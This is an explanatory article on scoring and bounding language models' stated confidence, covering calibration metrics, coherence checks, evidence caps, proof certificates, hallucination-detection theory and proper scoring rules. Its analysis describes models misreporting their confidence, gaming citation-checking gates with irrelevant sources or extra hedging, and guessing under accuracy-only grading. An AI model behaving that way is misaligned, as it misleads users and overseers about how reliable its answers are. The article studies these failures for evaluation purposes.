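# Can Formal Rules Bound a Language Model's Claimed Certainty? The Limits of Scoring Confidence After Generation

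## What is a language model's stated confidence, and how is it scored?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. When a user asks it a question and how sure it is of the answer, it writes an answer and a number, such as 75 out of 100. That number is its stated confidence, the probability it gives that the answer is right. If the number were reliable, a reader could use it to decide which answers to check, and a program could use it to decide which ones to act on. But the model writes the number by the same process as the answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that the number is accurate.

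Engineers put a scoring layer after the model. This layer is any procedure outside the model that scores, changes, caps or filters its stated confidence once the answer exists. It might be a rule that sends every answer with confidence below 0.7 to a human, or a correction curve fitted to thousands of graded answers. How much such a layer can guarantee depends on where the confidence number comes from and what it will be used for.

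### Where a confidence number comes from

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask the model to state it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that requested a whole number from 0 to 100 with each four-option question and explained that 25 means a random guess. This method works with any model, including commercial ones that return only text.

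Confidence can also be read from token probabilities. At every step the model computes a probability for each token that could come next, so on a multiple-choice question one can take the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescale them to sum to 1. A variant called P(True) shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability of the token "true". Free text is harder because, as Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, many different strings can express one answer. They also note that later stages of training skew the token probabilities. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found another problem with models that reason in writing before they answer. If the reasoning ends with a sentence that names option C, the probability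 of the token "C" reflects that sentence more than the strength of the case for C.

One can also ask a model the same question twenty times, with some randomness in its answers, and count how often they agree. If 14 of the 20 answers mean the same thing, the confidence is 0.7. This takes twenty runs instead of one, and it measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets 1.0.

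These numbers can disagree within one model. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which a model learns from the prompt that a coin lands heads 70% of the time and repeats that figure correctly when asked, but simulates the tosses with different probabilities. Studies also differ on which number is best. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the written number outperformed token probabilities, and other work in which no way of asking was best in every setting. Michael and colleagues found that the written number did slightly better in the three models where they could compare. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense had models rate every option of a question, including the wrong ones, and found that P(True) was closer to the truth than a written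 percentage in all six chat models.

### Four measures on ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and a marker with the answer key writes 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
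| 8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |

A model is calibrated if, among its answers with confidence c, a share c is correct. This model is not calibrated. All five of its answers at 0.9 are correct, so that confidence is too low by 0.1. Three of its five answers at 0.8 are correct, a share of 0.6, so that confidence is too high by 0.2.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, ignoring their sign and weighting each group by its share of the answers:

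ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|

Here the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. Real confidences are more scattered, so researchers sort them into bins b, often ten of equal width, and the result depends on the bins. If all ten answers go into one wide bin, the mean confidence is 0.85 and the accuracy is 0.8. The ECE drops to 0.05, though the model has not changed, because the underconfident and overconfident halves now partly cancel.

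The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence p and outcome y, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

The last column of the table sums to 1.45, so the score is 0.145. The two wrong answers account for 1.28 of the 1.45. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is best when the report equals the reporter's belief.

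Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. Eight right and two wrong answers make 16 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in ten of them and ties in six, so AUROC = (10 + 3) / 16 = 0.81.

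If every confidence in the table is changed to 0.8, the model becomes perfectly calibrated, because eight of the ten answers are right, and its ECE falls from 0.15 to 0. But AUROC falls to 0.5, and the confidences no longer help a reader decide which answers to check. Someone who chose between the two sets of confidences by ECE alone would still pick this one. The Brier score does reflect the loss, rising from 0.145 to 0.16.

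The Brier score is limited too, because it mixes accuracy with calibration. In ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied at 0.103, although Gemini answered more questions correctly (82.7% against 76.0%) and Claude was better calibrated, with a lower ECE (0.069 against 0.086).

### What it could mean to bound certainty

A person who asks for formal limits on a model's claimed certainty may want calibration, which means that the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy on average. For example, answers given with a confidence of 0.8 should be right four times in five.

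Or the person may want few errors among the answers that get through. A threshold with deferral serves this goal: answers below the threshold go to a human or are withheld. In the table above, a threshold of 0.85 lets through five answers, all correct, at an answer rate of 50%. Calibration is not sufficient for this, because with the flat 0.8 any threshold accepts either every answer, including the errors, or none. Nor is it necessary. Dividing every confidence in the table by ten makes the numbers far too low as probabilities, but a threshold of 0.085 still selects the same five correct answers.

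The most demanding standard is an honest report, meaning a stated confidence equal to the probability supported by the model's own information. Michael and colleagues ask that a model "faithfully report the probability that it is correct, conditional on its own limitations".

Calibration and the error rate of accepted answers describe outcomes, so anyone with a batch of answers and the answer key can compute them without examining the model's internals. Honesty depends on whether the stated confidence matches what the model's information supports, which the answer key doesn't show. If that information supports 0.99 for each of the first five answers and 0.61 for each of the other five, a model that states 0.8 for all ten is calibrated over the batch but misreports its confidence in every answer. A model can also be honest but poorly calibrated. When the training text repeats a false date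 often enough, the model's information may support 0.95 for that date. Stating 0.95 is then honest, but the model will look badly overconfident on a batch of such questions.

There is no agreed way to measure how much confidence a model's information supports. Token probabilities and agreement among samples are the obvious candidates, but they have the defects already described, and training does not clearly produce a better measure. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to predict their own accuracy on factual questions before answering. On questions close to the training data, the predictions followed true accuracy. In other domains, they followed how concentrated the model's own answers were, so a model that consistently gave the same wrong answer would predict high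 accuracy. Whether such a prediction is honest depends on what counts as the model's information, so any rule meant to enforce honesty must first define that.

### How overconfident models are in 2026

Language models are overconfident on average, though this depends a lot on how difficult the questions are. Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and tested 11 models, from the generation of OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. Mean stated confidence was 88%, and mean accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law-school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, but nearly all of them were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

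The same researchers built a test called LifeEval that varies only difficulty. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the real probability. On average, the models stated 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the real figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the twenty-year margin, where it was 92.0%. Their stated confidence rose with the real probability, but not by enough. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is noise, since confidence that follows accuracy only loosely will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Models that write out long reasoning before answering did much better on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others.

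Newer models fit the pattern fairly well. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave flagship models a chart-reading quiz in which most questions were easy for them. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, with 97.1% of its answers right and an average stated confidence of 89.3. GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly exact (97.1% right, 97.9 stated), and Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident (84.3% right, 97.8 stated). Sánchez also had six flagships search a folder of financial documents padded with irrelevant files. On questions that needed five linked look-ups, accuracy fell to between 38% and 71%, and Sánchez reports that the models' stated confidence was the same whether they were right or wrong. These percentages are rough because there were only seven such questions, with three runs each.

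Larger tests on hard material find larger gaps. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with images. All eight were overconfident. Even Claude Sonnet 5 overstated its accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, and the largest gap was 59.6 points. *MSQA* (2026), a test of factual questions from many languages and cultures, found that most models were right only 20 to 50% of the time when they stated confidence above 90%. Their ECE ranged from 0.34 for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort to 0.68 for Qwen3-Next.

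The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, shows calibration improving over time. At the exam's launch, models scored below 10% with calibration errors above 80 points. The top entry now gets 54.8% right with an error of 39. (This error is a root-mean-square version, which weights large gaps more heavily than ECE does.) Higher accuracy explains part of the fall in error, since a model that always states 90% looks better calibrated as soon as it gets more answers right. Accuracy can't explain the whole fall, because the second-placed entry is less accurate, at 46.5%, but has an error of only 20. The test is also biased towards finding overconfidence, because its makers kept questions that several frontier models had already got wrong.

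ConfidenceBench is the most favourable to the models. On its 200 private questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident throughout, and its Brier score of 0.103 was about the same as the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, at 0.367, although it is newer than several models that beat it. More reasoning usually helps, but not always. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), which compares confidence before and after solving a problem, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was substantially less calibrated on logic questions after working through them.

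A model's stated probabilities can also be far from its actual success rate and still rank problems well. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its mean forecast on the 87 that survived an audit was 0.617, but it resolved nine, a rate of 0.103. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 0.5 every time. The AUROC was 0.714, and the ranking would still have saved a mathematician time, since the 17 problems with forecasts of 0.75 or more yielded four solutions and the other 70 yielded five. The model was forecasting future success, which is harder than judging a finished answer, and picking problems by their high forecasts tends to collect overestimates.

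Ranking answers by stated confidence is also unreliable. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on the narrow task its title describes. In five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a stated confidence was mostly evidence of which model had produced it.

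### What post-training does to calibration

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant by post-training it on instructions and on human or automatic ratings. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured how post-training affects calibration in six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using token probabilities as the measure of confidence. On MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, they compared each base model with its post-trained version, which they tested both with a plain prompt and inside its chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's.

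The base models had an average ECE of about 0.06. Post-training raised it by 0.131 and the chat template by another 0.027, to about 0.22, while accuracy improved by a few percentage points. The increase in ECE varied widely by model. It rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B. When models were asked to write their confidence as a percentage, the post-trained versions were again worse calibrated than the base versions.

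Why post-training does this is less certain. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites an account by Xie and colleagues in which imitating example answers leaves confidence roughly calibrated, while optimising for reward inflates it. Michael and colleagues suggest that human raters may prefer an assured tone. Comparing base and finished models cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the finished models have usually gone through both kinds of training.

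Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed each model the same question and answer, with the answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked how likely it was to be correct. The written percentage was 18.1 points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, at 11.2 points. Moving the answer to the user's turn before asking is a simple remedy, and it reduced the calibration error in nearly every case. The experimenters had placed all four options in the assistant's turn, including the three wrong ones, so an answer's position was no evidence that it was correct, even if having written an answer may ordinarily be some evidence for it. The bias therefore bears on honesty more than on calibration, because at most one of the two numbers can be the honest report.

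## What can fixed rules check without knowing the right answer?

Measuring calibration requires an answer key, which most questions people ask a model lack. Without a key, a fixed rule can still compare a model's reports with each other, check them against cited evidence, or verify a calculation in the output.

Rules that use only a model's output can find some errors, but they can't certify that the model is calibrated. Suppose a model writes the same 1,000 answers, each with a confidence of 0.9, in two possible worlds. In one world 900 of the answers are right, and in the other 500 are. Any such rule returns the same result in both worlds, even though the model is calibrated only in the first.

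### Coherence

The probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to 1. If a model gives 0.9 to a claim and 0.4 to its negation, the total is 0.3 too high. At least one of the two probabilities must therefore be off by 0.15 or more, but the rule doesn't show which one.

A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti extends this to any finite set of events. A set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that some single probability distribution could produce all of them, if and only if nobody can bet against them and be sure of a profit. Such a set of bets is known as a Dutch book. Against 0.9 and 0.4, a bettor sells half of a one-dollar bet on each side. The bettor collects 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65 dollars, pays out 0.50 whichever side wins, and keeps 0.15. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the largest guaranteed profit as a measure of incoherence:

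ℓ(p) = max over stakes b with Σ|b_i| ≤ 1 of [ min over outcomes j of Σ b_i (M_ij − p_i) ]

Here p_i is the stated probability of event i, b_i is the stake on it (negative for a bet against), and M_ij is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The measure also equals the distance from the reports to the nearest coherent set, where distance is the largest change to any single report. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that, because the theorem holds in both directions, a set of reports with zero profit passes every further coherence test on the same reports.

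Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. They asked about 14 linked events per stock, each in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ran from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ran only from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), but coherence depended heavily on how the researchers asked. For GPT-OSS-120B, putting all 14 events into one query removed nearly all the incoherence, while adding an irrelevant note that the requester's phone battery was at 70% increased it.

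Newer models' probabilities mostly add up correctly in simple cases. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation rule on more than half of question pairs. They counted a violation as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven recent models and found that their probabilities for a set of alternatives typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. The models failed when they had to reason through something they could only infer.

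In one of Potash's items, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often each source was right before. The correct probability of closure is 0.307. In separate sessions, the model also gives the probability that one newspaper is careful (correctly 0.258) and the probability of closure if the paper is careful (0.114) or careless (0.374). By the law of total probability, the overall probability of closure must equal the average of the two conditional ones, weighted by how likely the paper is to be careful or careless. Here, 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the figures calculated from their other answers by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger gaps that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, so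 averaging over repeated questions would not remove them.

These gaps work as warnings, because within every model, answers with a large gap had 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of answers with almost none. But even answers with almost no gap had an average error equivalent to 5 to 10 percentage points near the middle of the scale. Some of that error comes from items with words like "usually", which a model has to turn into numbers. The check also doesn't show which figure to trust. When the gap was large, the recombined figure was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% for Haiku.

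The results also depend on how the layer reads the model's confidence. A second 2026 paper titled *Beyond Calibration* tested the negation rule on 480 pairs of questions about which of three labels fits a text. For the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, written probabilities missed the required sum by 0.122 on average, and token probabilities missed it by 0.293. The model answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 pairs when its answers were read from token probabilities. Its written probabilities leaned towards "yes" to both. Jev, a model built to return probabilities instead of text, had a smaller average miss of 0.064.

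Confidence reports can satisfy every rule without being informative, though. In that test, a system could do so by giving 1/3 to every "the label is X" and 2/3 to every "the label is not X", whatever the text. Extreme confidence also passes easily. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) checked whether a Qwen model's confidence on a two-step question equalled the product of its confidences on the steps. The model's written confidences missed by only 0.060, because nearly all of them were close to 1 and 1 × 1 = 1. Confidences based on agreement among samples missed by 0.257. Yet on a separate set of factual questions, the written confidences had a calibration error of 0.778, against 0.251 for agreement among samples, so a layer that chose its measure by this check would have chosen the much worse one. The written confidences did fail another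 rule, that confidences in mutually exclusive answers to one question should sum to 1. They missed that total by about 5.

A fixed rule can sometimes detect a calibration error without knowing the right answers. If exactly one of three labels applies to each text, then one of the three statements "the label is X" is true, so their probabilities should average 1/3. Jev's average was 0.380. A model that averages exactly 1/3 may still be poorly calibrated, because it could favour the wrong label on every text.

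A layer can also repair incoherent reports in a way that is guaranteed to reduce their total squared error, whether the claim is true or false. If a model reports 0.9 for a claim and 0.4 for its negation, the layer can lower each by 0.15, to 0.75 and 0.25. The sum of the squared errors then falls from 0.17 to 0.125 if the claim is true, and from 1.17 to 1.125 if it is false. But if the claim is true, the report on the claim itself gets worse, and the user may see only that report. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts a forecast in a similar way against the model's answers to related questions, then returns only the adjusted forecast for the original question. It became more coherent on the rules it used, but not reliably more accurate or more coherent on other rules.

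Coherence is no evidence of honesty either. A model whose information supports a probability of 0.9 for a claim can report 0.6 and still pass a coherence check, as long as it reports 0.4 for the claim's negation.

### Caps and gates tied to evidence

Another kind of fixed rule caps confidence according to the evidence an answer cites, for example "no source, no more than 0.8". This bounds the claimed certainty, but its effect on calibration depends on how often the answers it caps are correct.

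| Group | Share right | Error at 0.95 | Error under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts | 60% | 35 points too high | 20 points too high |
| Textbook facts | 97% | 2 points too low | 17 points too low |

The cap takes 15 points off the first group's error and adds 15 to the second's, so the average error stays at 18.5 points. A standard ECE calculation would miss this because it would put all the answers in one bin, where the accuracy is 78.5%. The ECE would fall from 0.165 to 0.015, and the layer would look almost perfectly calibrated even though every answer's confidence was off by at least 17 points. The Brier score also improves, but much less, from 0.196 to 0.169.

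Any single cap has this problem when the groups differ and the rule can't tell them apart. The missing source is useful only to the extent that it predicts error, and measuring that requires marked answers. For the textbook facts, the cap also prevents an honest report, because the model may have good grounds for 0.97 but can't state it.

Caps also interact with thresholds. If a program accepts only answers with confidence above 0.85, capping unsourced answers at 0.8 sends them all to a human, including textbook facts. The model can then get more answers accepted by attaching a source to everything, and a rule that only checks for a citation will accept an irrelevant one.

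Some schemes check each claim against its evidence. *Knowledization* (Jiao, Ho and colleagues, 2026) does this without a numeric cap on confidence. It keeps separate records of whether the available observations could establish a claim, how far the actual evidence supports it, and which source deserves the credit. A claim is admissible if it has the same truth value in all states of the world that would produce the same observations. For example, a claim about an object's distance can fail this test if the system loses its range sensor, because near and far objects may then produce the same readings. A stored map might still make the claim plausible, and the model might still be confident, but neither makes up for the missing observation. The scheme can certify a claim, reject it or leave it unresolved, so it doesn't treat a claim as refuted just because it found no proof.

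The weak point is an earlier step, where a program turns evidence into specific claims about specific objects. Jiao and colleagues warn that no later certificate can repair an error made here. In their operational tests, exact grounding accuracy (how often a claim was tied to the correct objects and records) was only 0.173. Their studies on natural data did not establish a benefit in real use.

A gate is harsher than a cap. It splits an answer into claims, tests each for particular faults such as false precision or a citation that doesn't support the text, and blocks the whole answer if any claim fails a serious test. This gives a reviewer a specific fault to dispute instead of a single quality score. But a model can pass many such gates by hedging more without being right more often, and a layer that counted gate failures would record this as progress. If another language model runs the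 tests, it may also make the same mistakes as the model it is checking.

### What a proof can cover

When part of an output has a formal specification, a computer can check a proof that the part meets it. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) uses Lean, a programming language whose small core program accepts a proof only if every step follows. Koomullil distinguishes computational from semantic verification. Computational verification shows that an output meets a stated specification given its inputs, for instance that supported claims make up exactly 82.3% of an answer by weight. Semantic verification, which Koomullil doesn't attempt, would show that a diagnosis is correct and would require a formal description of the world.

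One certificate tracks support and contradiction separately for each claim and blocks the answer if the contradicted share exceeds a limit. Koomullil gives the example of a medical tool that reports 95% support for recommending a drug, even though the official label it retrieved contradicts its claim that the patient's kidney function is within the permitted range. Lean can prove that the gate applies the limit correctly, but a language model still decides which passages contradict which claims. This is one of five assumptions that the framework lists but can't prove. The other four concern which sentences are paraphrases, how an answer splits into claims, how much confidence each reasoning step deserves, and whether repeated samples are independent.

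In a test on public question-answering data, the gate caught every planted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound cases. A baseline that compared texts by similarity had to block at least 26.6% of sound cases to catch every contradiction. The result is promising, but it comes from the fifth version of a protocol whose hypotheses Koomullil had revised along the way, and planted contradictions may be easier to find than natural ones. The gate cannot catch an error that the model repeats in every sample if a corrupted document collection contains the same error.

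A certificate could also prove that the system never outputs an answer without a source at a confidence above 0.8, though not that 0.8 is the right cap. Koomullil conjectures that, without labelled data from outside, no system can prove that its own confidence scores are calibrated. He leaves this as a conjecture because a full statement needs careful assumptions about how the data arise. The two worlds at the start of this section already show this for a rule that reads only the output.

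Formal proof works best when the answer is itself mathematical. If Lean accepts a model's proof, the formal theorem holds, and the model's stated confidence adds no further evidence for it. But the theorem may not express what the user asked.

### A theorem about detecting hallucinations

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) set up a game to ask whether an algorithm that sees only true statements can learn to tell if a model hallucinates.

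An adversary picks the true language K from a countable list of candidate languages L₁, L₂, and so on. Each candidate is a set of statements, which can be thought of as everything true in one possible world. The adversary also picks a set G, which contains everything the model can output. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. The adversary then shows the detector the statements of K one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, so that each eventually appears. After each statement, the detector can make finitely many queries about whether a given statement belongs to a given candidate or to G. It then outputs a guess about whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds "in the limit" if all its guesses are correct from some finite step onwards.

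By the theorem, a collection of languages allows such detection if and only if it is identifiable in the limit. In the identification problem, which E. Mark Gold posed in 1967, the learner sees the same stream of examples and must eventually settle on K itself. Dana Angluin later worked out exactly which collections allow this, and few do.

To prove one direction, we run an algorithm that identifies K and compare more and more of the model's possible outputs with the algorithm's current guess. Once the guess is right, this comparison will eventually find any false statement in G. For the other direction, we start with a detector. At each step, we keep the candidates that contain every example so far, run the detector on each as if it were the model's output, and choose the first candidate on the list that the detector clears. If a wrong candidate lacks some true statement, the examples eventually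 eliminate it. If it contains all of K and more, it counts as hallucinating and the detector eventually rejects it, which leaves only K.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with candidates that consist of the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, and state that detection is impossible there. That example is mistaken, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually identifies the right candidate, but the theorem is unaffected. A standard collection from identification theory does show the problem. Its candidates are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all positive whole numbers. Suppose the model outputs every positive whole number. The adversary repeats 1 until the detector guesses "hallucinates", which it must do eventually because K might be {1}. The adversary then repeats 2 until the detector makes the same guess, because K might be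 {1, 2}, and continues with 3, 4 and every later number. The finished stream contains all the numbers, so K was the full set and the model never hallucinated, but the detector was wrong infinitely often.

The second version of the game removes this obstacle by marking errors. The adversary lists every possible statement and correctly marks each one as true or false. The detector checks whether the model can produce any statement marked false and reports a hallucination as soon as it finds one. Because the list is complete, the detector will eventually find a false statement if the model can produce one, and otherwise it never raises an alarm. This works for every countable collection.

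Karbasi and colleagues argue that their simplifications mostly favour the detector, which has unlimited computing power and clean data, so the negative result should also hold in practice. That is reasonable for a detector with no further assumptions, but the theorem doesn't rule out useful detectors. It covers only detectors that must judge the model's whole output set perfectly, and one false statement leads to the same verdict as a million. Real models do produce false statements, so that verdict is already known. A user wants to know whether a particular answer is wrong, but the theorem's setup doesn't include prompts, verdicts on individual answers or probabilities.

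The positive result is just as far from practice. "In the limit" sets no bound on how many marked statements the detector needs, and the detector cannot determine when its guesses have become permanently correct. Until they have, it may fail to flag an error only because the relevant false statement hasn't come up. Guaranteeing an error rate on finite marked samples requires a different kind of result, with assumptions about how the sample was drawn.

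### Who marks the answers

The second game assumes that every mark is correct, and a single wrong one breaks the detector. If a true statement that the model can produce is marked "false", the detector reports a hallucination from then on. Karbasi and colleagues leave noisy marks as an open problem.

In practice, marks come from people, reference answers or other models, all of which are sometimes wrong. People also often disagree about the right answer. *Beyond Calibration* drew some of its items from a collection in which 100 people had labelled each text. On one item, 60 chose "contradiction", 37 "neutral" and 3 "entailment". A model that gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.6 matches the share of annotators who chose it. But if the answer key records only the majority label, "contradiction" counts as right, and on a batch of such items the model would look 40 percentage points underconfident.

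Automatic marking is cheaper but introduces its own errors. Paleka and colleagues built part of their answer key with an AI search tool and estimated its error rate at under 5%. In the main experiments of Matta and colleagues, one Qwen model both wrote the answers and served as the evaluation model. Errors can also arise before marking. When Potash re-ran the program that extracts probabilities from the models' text, 125 of Claude Haiku's 1,890 recorded values changed.

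Suppose that a grader gives the wrong mark 5% of the time, at random, to right and wrong answers alike. If the true accuracy is a, the measured accuracy is

0.95a + 0.05(1 − a) = 0.05 + 0.9a

A model that reports 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time will have a measured accuracy of 90.5% and look overconfident. A recalibration map fitted to the grader's marks would then lower confidence levels that were already accurate. The distortion is worst where errors are rare. Among 1,000 accepted answers of which 10 are wrong, the grader marks about 59 as wrong, and about 50 of those are right. Anyone who sets a threshold from these marks will defer far more answers than necessary.

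Errors that the grader shares with the model are harder to correct than random errors, which can be corrected if someone knows their rate. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.95 confidence and gets 80 right. The grader, trained on similar text, marks those 80 as right along with 15 of the 20 false answers, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. No score computed from those marks will reveal the problem, and training on them would teach the model to stay confident in the 15 false answers. To find the problem, someone has to mark a sample again using evidence that neither the model nor the first grader relied on.

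## When does a scoring rule reward an honest report?

If the marks are correct, we can score each stated confidence against its outcome. Some scoring formulas give a model its best expected score when it states exactly the probability that its information supports, while others reward it for exaggerating or for guessing when it has almost no information.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

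Let p be the probability of being right that the model's information supports, and r the confidence it states. The Brier score charges (1 − r)² if the answer is right and r² if it is wrong, so the expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report. The second, (r − p)², is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the lowest expected loss. If p = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 when the model states 0.7 and 0.25 when it states 0.9.

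Other equally plausible formulas fail this test. If the loss is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, the same model's expected loss is 0.42 if it states 0.7 but only 0.30 if it states 1. The model therefore minimizes its expected loss by stating 1 for every answer to which it assigns more than a 50% chance of being correct.

Under the logarithmic score, the loss is −ln r for a right answer and −ln(1 − r) for a wrong one. The slope of the expected loss is (r − p) / (r(1 − r)), which is negative when r < p and positive when r > p, so the minimum is again at r = p. The two scores differ most on confident errors.

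| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

Under the logarithmic score, one wrong answer at full confidence makes the average loss infinite, however good the other answers are. A single grading mistake on a very confident answer can therefore dominate the result. The Brier score has the opposite weakness, because a model that states 1 when its probability of being correct is 0.99 raises its expected loss by only 0.0001, so it has almost no incentive to distinguish one error in a hundred from none.

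Both scores reward the model for predicting the grader's mark, which can differ from the truth. If the grader errs 5% of the time, as in the earlier example, a model with p = 0.99 does best by stating 0.941. The derivation also takes the answer as fixed, but training on the score can change the answer. Finally, it assumes that the model gains nothing from its report except the score, which is false when high confidence is itself rewarded.

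### Marking that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models don't score confidence. They give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing does better whenever p is above zero.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that grading models on accuracy helps hallucinations persist. They compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on only 2.6%. It therefore scores higher on accuracy despite making more than three times as many errors.

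They also surveyed ten benchmarks used in four prominent leaderboards. According to the table in *Why language models hallucinate*, the 2025 preprint of the same work, nine of the ten give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest that "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

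One of the nine, *Humanity's Last Exam*, does report calibration error next to accuracy. But Kalai and colleagues point out that a model has zero calibration error if it answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time. That model may well be honest, but a user who ignores low-confidence warnings would still read only false answers.

### A penalty that sets a threshold

Their remedy starts from an old idea, the penalty for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is

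p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t) turns this into p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when p exceeds t.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The preprint has 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds, but the *Nature* version has 3.) A model with p = 0.8 has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points if it answers, so it should answer. At p = 0.7 the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. A rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining creates the same incentive.

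This score reveals less than a stated confidence does. At t = 0.75, a model with p = 0.76 and one with p = 0.99 both answer, so the rule rewards only being on the correct side of the threshold.

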